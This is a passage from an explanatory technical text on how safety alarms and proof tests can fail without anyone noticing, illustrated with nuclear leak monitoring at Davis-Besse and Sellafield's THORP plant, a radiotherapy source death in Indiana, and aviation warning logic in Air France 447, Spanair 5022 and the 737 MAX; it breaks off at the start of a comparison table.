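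Nothing inside these monitors had broken. The sensor would respond normally to a radioactive source, and an electronic test signal would set off the alarm. Staff therefore had no reason to declare the monitors inoperable, so they weren't required to take the substitute samples.

The unavailability formula doesn't work for a failure like this. Better fuel affects every monitor that relies on radioactive coolant, often at about the same time, so the failure is a common-cause one. The next proof test doesn't end it, because the monitor passes. For a leak of one gallon a minute that staff need to know about within an hour, the monitor's hidden downtime is 100%, not 1.75%, for as long as the coolant stays clean.

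The NRC had anticipated the issue in its 1981 review plan, *Reactor Coolant Pressure Boundary Leakage Detection*. Reviewers were to verify that the monitors were sensitive enough over the full range of expected operating conditions, and staff had to account for the coolant's radioactivity when converting a monitor's reading into gallons a minute. But reviewers used the plan when a company applied to build or operate a station. If the fuel improved many years later, a sound calculation in the application would be out of date.

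After the notice, the industry proposed changes to the standard rules, and in January 2011 the NRC made a version of them available for stations to adopt. Before this, the rules had no entry for a station whose only working leak monitor was the gas monitor. The new entry requires air samples every 12 hours and gives staff seven days to restore another monitor.

The changes also clarified the meaning of "operable", which the NRC says depends on the design assumptions in each station's licence. A gas monitor can therefore count as operable even if today's coolant is too clean for it to detect a one-gallon-a-minute leak within an hour. The rules now treat gas monitors in general as weak instruments and limit how long a station can rely on one alone, so that nobody has to notice when a particular monitor has become insensitive.

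However, the substitute is not fully independent, because very clean coolant would weaken the air sample too. The NRC compares the sample's ability to detect a leak with that of a particulate monitor, which also measures radioactivity. EPRI estimates that, with no failed fuel, a particulate monitor needs about 10 minutes to detect a one-gallon-a-minute leak and a gas monitor about 80, so the sample should still be an improvement. Clean coolant doesn't weaken the water balance, which measures the amount of water lost.

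Eight years after the notice, workers at the Oconee station in South Carolina found that their instrument couldn't meet the one-hour requirement, also because of better fuel. Neither the notice nor the station's routine tests had revealed the fault before then. The workers recalibrated the instrument and changed their procedures to use the radioactivity actually present in the coolant. Oconee and McGuire had the same owner, so the company whose report had prompted the notice still had the fault at another station. Lochbaum accuses the owner of ignoring the notice and criticises the NRC for tolerating this.

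### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse station in Ohio were repairing cracked nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel. When they cleared away deposits of boric acid, they found a hole in the steel about 178 mm long and 102 to 127 mm wide. Coolant had leaked through a crack, and the acid had eaten down to the thin stainless-steel lining on the inside of the lid. Chokshi and colleagues report that the damage had built up over a long period and that the station's programmes for inspecting the lid and correcting acid leaks had been ineffective.

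The station's unidentified leakage had stayed below the limit of one gallon a minute, so the limit never required a shutdown. Boric acid and rust from the leak repeatedly clogged the air monitors' filters. Staff treated this revealed failure as a maintenance problem and kept replacing the filters, which kept the monitors running. But the clogging was also evidence of the leak, and a rule that only requires staff to repair or replace a faulty instrument doesn't require them to find out what caused the fault.

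Using the monitors more sensitively might have helped, but probably not enough. According to EPRI, leaks of less than 0.01 gallons a minute, a hundredth of the limit, can cause serious acid corrosion if nobody finds them early, and the usual monitors can't detect leaks that small while a reactor is running.

The limit was meant for a different hazard, a cracked pipe bursting. Many reactor pipes are tough enough that a crack should leak noticeably before the pipe bursts, so a leak limit gives operators time to shut down. Chokshi and colleagues couldn't find a clear technical basis for the one-gallon figure in the 1973 guidance. The guidance's first draft said only that a crack leaking at that rate would be less than half the size needed for a pipe to fail. Later research found a good margin of safety for many pipes, but that margin is little guide to how fast a slow drip of boric acid can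 dissolve the steel around it.

Staff usually find such small leaks by looking for white boric acid crystals during a shutdown. This scheduled check needs no alarm, but the head is hard to inspect. EPRI cites high radiation, many nozzles that block the view, and very little space under the insulation. Nobody can enter the area while the reactor is running.

Inspectors had already found similar cracks at France's Bugey station in 1991. The French regulator then ordered the national power company to replace its reactor heads and to monitor them continuously for leaks until it did. The company helped develop a detector for two short-lived radioactive gases in the coolant. According to EPRI's survey, the detector has a sensitivity of 0.13 gallons a minute when it draws air from the whole containment building, and would be much more sensitive if it drew air from just above the head.

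In the United States, the NRC changed what its inspectors do with readings below the limit. The NRC's *Change Notice 05-003* (2005) tells them to follow the trend in unidentified leakage at each station. Once a month, an inspector obtains the average and the standard deviation (a measure of how much the readings normally vary) for the previous three months. The inspector compares new readings with these figures every day, or every 72 hours if the station calculates its leakage only that often. Any of three patterns calls for action:

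- nine readings in a row above the average
- two out of three consecutive readings more than two standard deviations above it
- one reading more than three standard deviations above it

Suppose a station's average is 0.10 gallons a minute and its standard deviation is 0.02. The inspector would investigate after two readings above 0.14 or one above 0.16, although both thresholds are far below 1. If the readings vary only by chance and follow a normal distribution, each pattern has a probability of about 0.1% to 0.2% at any given point, so false alarms should be fairly rare.

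Some stations already acted on trends. Chokshi and colleagues describe one where unidentified leakage rose from 0.1 to 0.3 gallons a minute over four days. The station's own procedures required a shutdown from full power, even though the reading was less than a third of the limit.

Trending works best when a leak grows quickly. If a leak grows very slowly, the average rises with it, and a leak that has been steady for more than three months is already part of the average and no longer stands out. The tiny leaks that EPRI describes could also be hidden by normal variation. In the example, a leak of 0.01 gallons a minute is only half a standard deviation. It would make nine high readings in a row more likely, but only until the average caught up. Trending makes the gap much smaller, but stations still need to inspect the metal.

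### A proof test finds only what it exercises

The usual formula for hidden downtime assumes that a proof test finds every hidden fault. *Proof-test coverage* is the share of hidden faults that the test actually finds. Faults the test misses remain until someone replaces or completely overhauls the equipment, or needs it in an emergency.

Suppose the yearly test at the acid works finds only 80% of the gauge's hidden faults, and the works replaces the gauge every ten years. The hidden downtime is then about

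0.8 × 1.75% + 0.2 × 17.5% = 4.9%

The second percentage is ten times the first because those faults have ten years to accumulate. The test misses one fault in five, and those faults cause more than 70% of the hidden downtime. Monthly testing would hardly reduce that part, so the total would fall only to about 3.6%, compared with about 0.15% if the monthly test caught every fault.

Alarm horns can stop working without tests revealing the fault. Plants that process nuclear fuel must guard against a criticality accident, in which too much uranium or plutonium comes together and starts a chain reaction. The burst of radiation can kill people nearby, so detectors sound horns to signal that everyone should leave at once. NRC Information Notice 2005-28, issued on 31 October 2005, is titled *Inadequate Test Procedures Fails to Detect Inoperable Criticality Accident Alarm Horns*.

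A technician might expose a detector to radiation, see the alarm light come on at the control panel and record a pass. This would test the detector, the panel and the wiring between them, but not the horns. Under an NRC inspection procedure (2006), the system should produce its alarm signal within half a second, and people should be able to hear it throughout the area they need to leave. The horns should reach at least 75 decibels and be at least 10 decibels louder than the background noise. A test at the panel could confirm the half-second response, but someone has to sound the horns and listen in each area to know whether people there would hear them.

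The same limitation applies to the reactor leak monitors. The NRC's 1981 review plan calls for a small radioactive source inside each radiation monitor, so that staff can test the monitor while the reactor runs. This test shows that the sensor responds to radiation, but not that a leak of clean coolant would bring enough radiation to the sensor to be detected. For the sump, the plan calls for regular tests of the floor drains as well as the level gauge. If a drain is blocked, leaking water may not reach the sump, in which case even a working gauge will show no change.

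## Alarm-triggered checks: the Sellafield leak of 2004–2005 and the Indiana radiotherapy death of 1992

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield dissolved used nuclear fuel in nitric acid to recover the uranium and plutonium. In 2004 a pipe began to leak inside a sealed cell. The rising liquid should have set off an alarm that prompted staff to test the liquid for uranium, but the alarm never sounded. On 20 April 2005 a camera showed that about 83 cubic metres of highly radioactive liquid had escaped, more than three times the capacity of the tank that the pipe supplied.

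The cell's steel lining held all the liquid and nobody was hurt. The operator, British Nuclear Group Sellafield, pleaded guilty to three breaches of its licence, and a court fined it £500,000.

### How THORP should have detected a leak

The pipe fed one of two tanks where staff weighed and sampled the dissolved fuel. The tanks hung from rods, and stirring the liquid made them sway. After 11 years of this movement, the pipe cracked from metal fatigue where it joined the tank.

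Radiation kept people out of the cell, so staff had to look for leaks remotely. The cell had two sumps, low points where leaking liquid would collect. The buffer sump lay under the tanks, and the clarification sump under the centrifuges that cleaned the liquid. A gauge called a pneumercator measured the depth in each sump by bubbling air through the liquid. Staff kept a few litres of acid in the sumps so that the gauges always had something to measure, according to Burrows, Phillips and Milliken (2006) in *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield*, a paper from the operator's group of companies.

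Keeping acid in the sump was a sensible precaution, because a working gauge in a dry sump would read zero, just as a dead one would. With acid present, a reading near zero meant that either the acid or the gauge needed attention. The gauge therefore had a low alarm as well as a high alarm for possible leaks.

Staff had to take a sample from the sump after a high alarm. They also had to take one every three months, whatever the gauge read, according to Nuclear Engineering International's summary of the investigation by the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then part of Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The sumps should have contained only dilute acid, so uranium in a sample would have been strong evidence of a leak.

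On paper, THORP had both an alarm-triggered check and a scheduled one. But its safety case, the document that sets out why a plant is safe to run, assumed that staff would detect a leak within a few days, and only the gauge could detect leaks that quickly. A leak that began just after a quarterly sample could run for three months before the next one.

### A gauge left in low alarm

Staff struggled to add acid to the buffer sump and keep the depth between the two alarm levels. The gauge had been in low alarm for 85% of its operating time since 2000, according to Engineering X. Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)*, which quotes the inspectorate's report at length, says that supervisors routinely accepted this.

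The safety case treated a high alarm as significant but not a low one, and the instructions required an extra sample only after a high alarm. But a low alarm could mean either that there was too little acid or that the gauge was reading too low, and a gauge that reads too low may not alarm when the level rises. A low alarm that nobody could clear was therefore a revealed failure of the primary check. If the plant had treated the gauge as out of service and sampled more often until it was repaired, the extra sampling would have started years before the leak.

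When the camera showed the liquid, the gauge still showed a normal level. After staff reset the gauge remotely, its reading jumped from 0.2 to 1.8 metres, according to Nuclear Engineering International's account of the operator's board of inquiry.

The sources explain the false reading differently. Engineering X attributes it to a stuck float, which came free when someone tapped the tube around it. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) attributes it to low air flow, probably left over from earlier maintenance, and Burrows and colleagues also cite a troublesome pressure sensor. These explanations may be compatible, because many air-flow meters use a float in a tube, and a stuck float could make a weak flow look normal. The maintenance instructions covered calibration and pressure but not the float, so the gauge could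 pass its proof test without working.

### Nine months of evidence

The board of inquiry thought the crack had probably started to leak in July 2004 and opened much wider on 15 January 2005. The table lists the main evidence in order. THORP processed fuel in campaigns, each for one customer. The percentages are the differences between the amount of nuclear material that entered the plant in the fuel and the amount that staff measured in the tanks. Differences of up to 0.45% either way were normal.

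| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| **August 2004** | A difference of 0.59% for the July campaign | Staff did not consider it significant |
| **28 August** | Buffer sump sample: 50 grams of uranium per litre | The result did not reach decision-makers |
| **26 November** | Clarification sump sample: 9 grams per litre | No sign that anyone acted |
| **8–9 December** | Low alarms from the buffer sump gauge | Staff looked into them but fixed nothing |
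| **15 January 2005** | Buffer sump reading rises 8 cm and the cell warms by 3°C | No investigation; the level reading later returned to normal |
| **24 February** | Clarification sump sample: 60 grams per litre | No sign that anyone acted |
| **17 March** | A difference of 3% for the second campaign | Staff suspected a calculation error and kept working |
| **13–14 April** | Differences of 3.9% and 9% for the other two campaigns | Staff looked up the sump samples and requested a camera inspection |

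The gauge responded on 15 January, at least briefly. Burrows and colleagues write that any change in the reading was supposed to prompt an investigation. However, the operating instructions left operators to decide which changes were "unexpected". Operators did not normally monitor the cell's temperature.

Accounts of the total loss differ slightly. The inspectorate reported 83 cubic metres of liquid containing 22 tonnes of fuel, mostly uranium, with about 160 kilograms of plutonium. In April 2005 the operator calculated about 85 cubic metres and 19 tonnes of uranium. Greenpeace International's *Leak of Radioactive Liquor in the Feed Clarification Cell at BNG THORP* (2006) puts the volume at 84 cubic metres. The liquid normally contained 250 grams of uranium per litre, so 83 cubic metres would hold about 21 tonnes, which is between the two estimates.

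### The scheduled samples fail too

The quarterly sample should have limited the damage from a broken gauge. Staff used to take it monthly, and the inspectorate could not find out why the interval had changed. But the condition of the sampler mattered more than the longer interval.

To take a sample, staff ejected liquid from the sump into a small pot, which went to the laboratory. If they got the timing wrong, the pot arrived empty. From July 2003 until the leak came to light, sampling the buffer sump produced nine empty pots and one successful sample. Staff tried again after only two of the nine failures. While the pipe was leaking, they sent five empty pots and never repeated the attempt. Some evidence suggests that the problem went back to 1995.

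If one attempt in ten succeeds, monthly sampling gives a result about every ten months on average, and quarterly sampling about every two and a half years. Restoring the monthly interval would therefore have helped, but only a working sampler could have made the schedule reliable.

Greenpeace's review claims that the laboratory took an empty pot to mean an empty sump and recorded a zero. That would be a serious error, because it would make a failed test look like a reassuring result. But the inspectorate was satisfied that the sampling team had reported the empty pots correctly and that the plant's own staff had mostly failed to follow them up. The inspectorate's version is probably more reliable, because the review relied on published documents and described its findings as provisional.

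The one successful sample came on 28 August. It contained 50 grams of uranium per litre, about a fifth of the concentration of the undiluted fuel liquid, and the sump should have held none. A computer link between the laboratory and the plant's management system was down, so the laboratory faxed the result for someone to type in. Nobody entered it until the leak was discovered almost eight months later.

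The two results from the clarification sump were partly accidental, because sampling the buffer sump moved some of its liquid into the clarification sump, where the sampler worked well. Burrows and colleagues say operators overlooked the positive results mainly because they had so much other information to deal with.

### How the accounts exposed the loss

International inspectors monitored THORP to check that nobody diverted plutonium or uranium for weapons. To satisfy them, the operator calculated from reactor records how much nuclear material each customer's fuel should contain, then compared this with what it measured in the tanks. Liquid that leaked from the pipe never reached the tank, so it appeared in the accounts as a shortage.

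Staff did this calculation for every campaign, whether or not an alarm had sounded, and it didn't depend on the sump gauge or the sampler. It was a parallel check for leaks, although nobody had designed it as one.

The method was also slow and coarse as a leak detector. The second campaign's 3% difference appeared on 17 March, 47 days after the campaign ended on 29 January. At the plant's top rate of five tonnes of uranium a day, 0.45% is 22.5 kilograms, the amount in 90 litres of the liquid. A steady leak of less than 90 litres a day could have stayed within the normal range indefinitely, whereas a few litres would have made a clear difference in the sump.

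Even after an independent check confirmed the 3% difference, staff blamed the complicated calculation. An early figure for the third campaign showed no significant loss, so the problem seemed confined to one set of sums. All the staff the board interviewed had believed that a loss this large must be a paperwork error, not a leak. According to the US Department of Energy, they also reasoned that the sump alarm would alert operators to a major leak. The broken gauge raised no alarm, so it failed to trigger the conditional check and also gave staff a reason to doubt the accounts.

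Operations managers learned of the accountants' concern only after three high figures in a row. On 15 April someone requested a camera inspection for that weekend, with priority over production. The operations managers didn't know the reason, thought it was too much work for the weekend shift and postponed it to Monday. The shutdown and inspection took place on Tuesday, and the camera showed the liquid the next day.

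### How much the gate explains

Nobody checked the sump promptly when the leak began because the extra sample depended on a high alarm, and the gauge was in no condition to give one. If the leak started in July, this accounts for up to about eight weeks of the delay.

From 28 August, the laboratory had strong evidence of a leak. The 235-day delay that followed had more to do with how people handled the evidence than with what triggered the checks. A high alarm could still have shortened the delay, because supervisors took high alarms more seriously. But the required sample would have come from the same unreliable sampler, and the first pot could easily have been empty.

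The inspectorate said the direct causes of the delay were that the operator had not kept the leak detection equipment working and that staff had not followed key operating instructions. It blamed weak monitoring and management oversight for letting both problems continue. It also criticised a culture in which people ignored alarms and ran equipment that did not work. The plant had no formal log of long-standing alarms, so nobody could track whether their causes had been repaired. Teams disagreed about who was responsible for following trends in the plant's data, and many staff who might have done so had no training in the software.

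The operator also had a warning in 1998, when it discovered that a pipe in another THORP cell had leaked for years despite evidence of the leak in the sump level and samples. An internal investigation made 28 recommendations, most of them about sump monitoring, sampling and the gauges. The operator kept no formal record of how far staff had carried them out.

All this supports the inspectorate's emphasis on management, but some of the culture it described had practical causes. The sump was hard to fill, and the safety case gave low alarms no importance. The control screens also showed alarms from unrelated parts of the plant, and each new alarm pushed older ones down the list. A supervisor who ignored a low alarm was breaking the alarm instructions but acting in line with the safety case. Telling staff to be more vigilant would not have changed any of these conditions.

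### A radioactive source left in a patient

At THORP, the alarm that should have triggered the check never sounded. In the Indiana accident, by most accounts, an alarm sounded but people decided it was false.

Some cancer clinics treat tumours by placing a small, intensely radioactive source inside the body for a short time. A machine called an afterloader pushes the source, attached to the end of a wire, through a tube and then pulls it back into a shielded container. On 16 November 1992, staff at the Indiana Regional Cancer Center in Indiana, Pennsylvania, used an Omnitron 2000 afterloader to treat an 82-year-old woman. The wire broke during the treatment and left the iridium-192 source inside her.

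She died on 21 November. The county coroner attributed her death to acute radiation exposure and its consequences, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's federal investigation report, *Loss of an Iridium-192 Source and Therapy Misadministration* (1993). The source had an activity of 3.7 curies, or about 137 billion radioactive decays per second.

In the usual account of the accident, a radiation monitor in the treatment room alarmed, but the machine's console showed that the source was back in its container. Staff trusted the console and did not check the patient with a hand-held radiation meter. This conditional check would have shown in moments whether the source was still inside her, because a patient with no source inside her should give no unusual reading.

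If that account is right, staff had two instruments that disagreed, and they believed the one that measured the hazard less directly. A room monitor responds to the radiation itself, while a console that tracks the position of the wire can show a full retraction even if the end of the wire has broken off. The disagreement was a good reason to use the meter, whichever instrument staff trusted more.

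On 27 November, 11 days after the treatment, the source set off a radiation monitor at the entrance to a waste facility in Warren, Ohio, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Investigates Incident Involving Radioactive Source Used for Medical Treatment*. The cancer centre had not discovered the loss on its own. Its officials said they had carried out no treatments with the source since 16 November, so no later treatment had revealed that it was missing. The centre notified the NRC on 1 December and retrieved the source from a waste transfer station in Carnegie, Pennsylvania. By then the source had exposed more than 90 people to radiation.

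The entrance monitor had much in common with THORP's accounts. It belonged to a different organisation and did not depend on anyone at the cancer centre suspecting a problem, but its alarm came too late to save the patient.

On 7 December the wire of another Omnitron 2000 failed in almost the same way at a Pittsburgh centre run by the same company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Incident Investigation Team Goes to Pittsburgh to Probe Second Failure* (1992) reported the next day that fast action by medical staff appeared to have prevented a radiation injury. The company had known about the first broken wire for at least six days. The Pittsburgh staff may have reacted quickly because, unlike THORP's staff, they now thought such a failure was possible.

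### When a person judges the alarm

If someone decides whether an alarm is worth investigating, that person is part of the trigger. The share of alarms they act on is then a third factor in the gated pair's sensitivity, along with the shares that the two checks catch.

The acid works' gauge and laboratory together caught 72% of leaks when the technician responded to every alarm. If she responded to only half of the alarms, they would catch 36%, even though both worked as well as before.

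False alarms give her a good reason to respond less often. Suppose the gauge produces ten false alarms a year and the tank leaks once in ten years. The gauge will give one real alarm every 12.5 years on average, along with 125 false ones. A technician who assumes that every alarm is false will be right more than 99% of the time, but she will miss every leak. She could work at the plant for a decade without seeing evidence against her assumption.

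The US Department of Energy counts more than 100 spurious alarms from THORP's sump gauge between July 2004 and March 2005, of which operators investigated only two. The board of inquiry describes them as "low" and "low-low" alarms and dates the investigation to two consecutive days in December.

"Spurious" is a questionable word for these alarms. Although they were poor evidence of a leak, because a leak should raise the level, they did show that the gauge or the acid level needed attention. For most of those months, the gauge should have been detecting a leak. Operators also investigated so few of the alarms that they had little basis for deciding the rest were harmless.

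A supervisor's decisions about repeated alarms are closely linked, because whatever reason the supervisor has for ignoring the first alarm usually applies to the next. By the hundredth, the supervisor has also ignored 99 alarms without apparent harm. Repetition therefore raises the chance of a thorough investigation less than it would if the decisions were independent. With independent decisions, a 2% chance per alarm would give about an 87% chance of at least one thorough investigation in 100 alarms.

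It isn't possible to tell from THORP how much of this was due to the false alarms. The safety case also gave low alarms no weight, the alarm screen was crowded, and supervisors strongly believed that the plant would not leak. Any of these could have led them to ignore the gauge even if it had alarmed only occasionally.

A plant could require a sample after every alarm, so that sampling didn't depend on staff judgement. At THORP's rate of alarms, including low alarms in that rule would have required about three samples a week from a sump whose sampler usually produced an empty pot. Staff would probably have stopped following that rule too, unless someone had first repaired the gauge and the sampler.

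## Warnings that another signal can switch off: three aviation cases

THORP's sump gauge gave so many low alarms that supervisors stopped acting on them. Aircraft designers try to avoid this by switching a warning off when it would be false or irrelevant. A stall warning is irrelevant on a parked aircraft. A warning that the flaps are retracted would sound for most of every flight, because pilots retract the flaps soon after take-off. Many warnings therefore have an enabling signal, which lets them sound only in the right phase of flight or when their sensors have usable data.

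### Two conditions for one warning

A warning of this kind sounds only if two conditions are true at once:

(the detector finds the hazard) AND (the enabling signal is on)

| Detector | Enabling signal | What the pilots hear |
|---|---|---|
| **Finds the hazard** | On | The warning |
| **Finds the hazard** | Off | Nothing |
| **Finds no hazard** | On | Nothing |
| **Finds no hazard** | Off | Nothing |

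In the second row, the detector has found the hazard, but the pilots hear nothing. If the enabling signal is off by mistake, no alarm warns them of the mistake.

An enabling signal that sticks on is much less of a problem than one that sticks off, which is an unrevealed failure. When the signal sticks on, the failure is revealed because the warning sounds when it shouldn't, so the pilots complain and a technician repairs the fault.

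The warning's sensitivity is the detector's sensitivity multiplied by the share of hazards during which the enabling signal is on. Suppose a detector recognises 99% of stalls and its enabling signal is on for 99.99% of all flying time. If half of all stalls switch the signal off, the warning works in about 50% of stalls. Using the figure for all flying time would wrongly give about 99%, because airliners stall so rarely that these outages would hardly change that figure.

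### Air France 447

A wing stalls and loses lift when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The pilots have to lower the nose to recover. The Airbus A330's flight computers normally stop pilots from raising the angle that far. If the computers lose reliable airspeed data, they can no longer provide this protection, and the pilots depend on a stall warning, a synthetic voice that repeats "stall" followed by a sound like a cricket.

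On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, describes the sequence in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

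Then the stall warning stopped, although the stall had become much worse. The angle of attack was above 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

The A330 measures angle of attack with three sensors, which need enough air flowing past them to give a valid reading. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle readings as invalid and the stall warning can't sound. The BEA explains that this logic is mainly meant to prevent false warnings.

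By this stage the probes had thawed. But a Pitot probe faces forwards and reads too low when air meets the aircraft steeply from below, as it does in a deep stall. In the last recorded data, the aircraft was moving forwards at 107 knots over the ground and falling at about 108 knots. Ignoring wind, its speed through the air was about 150 knots, but the probes measured this badly because of the angle of the airflow. The stall itself was therefore turning off the signal that enabled the warning.

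This reversed the warning's usual meaning. The warning returned when the pilot pushed the nose down, because the angle of attack fell and the measurements became valid again, and it stopped when he pulled the nose up. It came back ten times in the last three minutes, and at least twice the pilot appears to have reacted by pulling up. The valid angle-of-attack readings never fell below 35 degrees.

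Pilots would normally take the end of a warning to mean they had done the right thing, but the cut-off can't explain why this crew failed to recover, because they had already heard the warning for 54 seconds without lowering the nose enough. The BEA doesn't list the cut-off as a cause. It cites poor training for stalls at high altitude, the shock of the autopilot disconnecting, the lack of a visual stall warning and several other factors.

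The cut-off probably affected the captain most. He returned to the cockpit from his rest just as the continuous warning ended, so he heard it only intermittently. The BEA says the repeated starts and stops certainly added to his confusion, but it was doubtless already too late to regain control.

The airspeed failure probably also cut the warning short while the aircraft was still easy to save. This effect is less well known, but its timing may have made it matter more. The angle that sets off the warning depends on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. Seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the iced probes gave very low speeds, which probably raised the threshold to about 10 degrees. The warning sounded twice, for a total of about 1.3 seconds, when the timings in the report indicate it should have sounded for more than five. The BEA suggests that these short bursts could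 have seemed spurious, which might have made the crew less likely to believe the long warning that followed.

The BEA recommended that Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, require a review of how stall warnings work when measured speeds are very low. A year earlier, the BEA had removed a recommendation on stall alarms from a draft report as "premature", Claims Journal (2011) reported. The removal drew criticism in the French press.

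### Spanair 5022

Airliners need their flaps and slats, the movable surfaces at the back and front of the wing, to take off safely at normal speeds. On 20 August 2008 the crew of a Spanair MD-82 at Madrid-Barajas airport forgot to extend them. The aircraft stalled just after leaving the ground and crashed, killing 154 of the 172 people on board.

The MD-82 has a take-off warning system that should sound a horn if pilots start a take-off with the flaps retracted. The system backs up the crew's own checklist, so it matters only if they make a mistake. In this case they had made one, but the horn did not sound.

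The crew had already abandoned one departure that day because a probe that measures outside air temperature was reading too high, Lacagnina (2012) reports in a Flight Safety Foundation article. They returned to the ramp, taxied out again about an hour late, and skipped critical checklist items.

The probe's temperature reading had reached 104°C, according to La Voz de Lanzarote's *One year since the accident that took the lives of 154 people*. The probe's heater, which keeps ice off and should run only in flight, had apparently come on while the aircraft was on the ground.

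This heater and the take-off warning got their information from the same part, a relay called R2-5. A relay is an electrical switch that another circuit operates, and this one changed position depending on whether the aircraft was on the ground or in the air. The two systems needed opposite things from it:

| Relay position | Probe heater | Take-off warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Ground** | Off | Enabled |
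| **Air** | On | Disabled |

If the relay was stuck in the "air" position while the aircraft stood at the gate, the heater would have run and the warning would have been disabled. The hot probe would then have been a visible symptom of an otherwise hidden failure.

*Conclusiones Spanair Congreso 21 04 2021* (2021), a document on the accident, says that maintenance staff disconnected the heater's circuit without finding the cause of the problem. They then released the aircraft under its minimum equipment list, which sets out what an aircraft may fly without. The list covered whether the MD-82 could fly without that heater, but it didn't prompt anyone to ask what else might have failed for the same reason. Disconnecting the circuit also removed the one visible sign that the relay might be faulty.

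This explanation fits the facts well, but investigators never proved it. *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2022), from Spain's accident investigation commission (CIAIAC), lists three examinations of the relay, in June 2009, October 2010 and March 2011. The commission named the warning's failure to sound as a contributing factor. But according to the Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, the commission couldn't reliably establish why the system had failed.

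The best evidence that the relay was at fault comes from other aircraft. *MD82, Madrid Barajas Spain, 2008*, a summary of the accident, reports many earlier cases worldwide in which a failed take-off warning was linked to the same heater fault. The relay is therefore a strong candidate, but other faults can also disable the warning. In 2007 an MD-83, an aircraft of the same family, lined up at Lanzarote without its flaps extended, and the crew got no warning. An anonymous post on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, *Spanair accident at Madrid*, says that a technician later found and reset a tripped circuit breaker for the left ground-control relay. The CIAIAC report lists the Lanzarote flight among earlier cases of unsafe take-off settings, but the detail about the breaker comes from the post.

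A pilot would have had a good chance of finding either fault by moving the throttles forward, with the aircraft parked and the flaps retracted, and listening for the horn. After an MD-82 crashed at Detroit in 1987, also without its flaps extended, the manufacturer advised airlines to change their procedures. Spanair began operating the type later. According to another post in the same forum discussion, *Spanair accident at Madrid*, the advice never reached Spanair's manuals because the manufacturer hadn't updated the aircraft's own manual.

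A 2008 EASA directive required crews to test the warning before every flight. Aircraft rules restrict some hidden failures anyway, and testing this often limits how long a permanent fault can go unnoticed to the time since the last departure. The test would be less reliable at catching a relay that sticks occasionally, since the relay might work during the test and fail on the runway.

### The 737 MAX disagreement alert

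The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. If their readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, one of them is probably wrong, and the pilots should see the message "AOA DISAGREE". Boeing intended this alert to be standard on every MAX.

Airlines could also buy an angle-of-attack indicator. The software mistakenly linked the alert to it, so the alert worked only if the airline had bought the indicator. Most airlines hadn't, so on their aircraft the condition for enabling the alert was false from delivery, even though no sensor or relay was at fault.

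Boeing said in a statement on 5 May 2019 that its engineers had found the error in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. The company reviewed the problem and decided that the missing alert didn't affect safety and that the repair could wait for the next planned update of the display software, due in 2020. Boeing discussed the problem with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) only after the first of two fatal crashes, and said its senior leaders hadn't known about it before then.

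That first crash was Lion Air flight 610, which killed 189 people off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157. In both cases a sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS, an automatic system that relied on that sensor alone, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The missing alert was a gap in monitoring but wasn't the sole cause of either crash, and MCAS would have responded to the false reading in the same way even if the alert had worked. Boeing hadn't told pilots about MCAS before the first crash.

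For Lion Air, the alert might have helped most on the day before the crash. Technicians had fitted a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high, and the aircraft then made one flight with the fault. The crew landed safely and reported the problems they had seen. Indonesia's investigators concluded that without a disagreement alert, the crew couldn't report one and the engineers couldn't use it to help identify the bad sensor. The alert would have triggered a conditional check, an inspection of the sensors before the next flight.

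The alert's value in the air is less certain. The pilots of both flights already had several other warnings, and they would not have learned how to stop MCAS from one more message.

When Boeing told the FAA about the missing alert in November 2018, the agency judged the risk to be low, though it later said that telling airlines sooner could have reduced confusion. The FAA's November 2020 directive set the conditions for the MAX to fly again. It required new display software so that the alert worked with or without the indicator, and changes to MCAS, including a comparison of both sensors.

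### The case for switching warnings off

Despite these accidents, switching off a warning is sometimes justified, because a false warning can make pilots do something dangerous. A stall warning, for example, calls for an immediate, forceful response.

The BEA studied 13 earlier flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. It counted nine stall warnings. Turbulence caused nearly all of them after the automatic protection had gone, when the pilots had made no distinct control inputs. All the aircraft stayed within their safe limits. Some crews deliberately descended after a warning, in one case by 3,500 feet, which takes an aircraft towards any traffic below.

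On a TAM flight in November 2003, at least two Pitot probes iced over, both pilots pulled the nose up, and the stall warning sounded several times. The pilots responded by pushing the nose down hard. The forces on the aircraft swung between nearly twice normal gravity and slightly less than zero, which would have lifted anyone not wearing a seat belt out of their seat. Those warnings had a real cause, so suppressing them would have been wrong, but pilots could react the same way to a spurious warning.

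Pilots, like THORP's supervisors, can come to distrust a warning. Several crews in similar airspeed failures told investigators that the stall warning had surprised them and seemed inconsistent with everything else.

Air France 447 also had a display, the flight director, that designers should probably have suppressed more. Its crossbars show pilots where to point the nose. They disappeared when the airspeeds became unreliable and came back by themselves when the airspeeds seemed consistent again. As the aircraft approached the stall, the bars indicated a slight nose-up movement, the opposite of what the pilots needed to do. Besides wanting the stall warning suppressed less, the BEA recommended reviewing whether pilots should have to switch the bars back on themselves, and reviewing the display logic so that the bars would disappear or give suitable orders during a stall warning.

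### Alternatives to silence

When a warning's data becomes invalid, designers can have the system tell the pilots that the warning is unavailable, keep the warning in the state it was in when the data was last valid, or enable it with a signal that the hazard doesn't disturb. The table shows how each option applies to the three cases.

| | Air France 447 | Spanair 5022 | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
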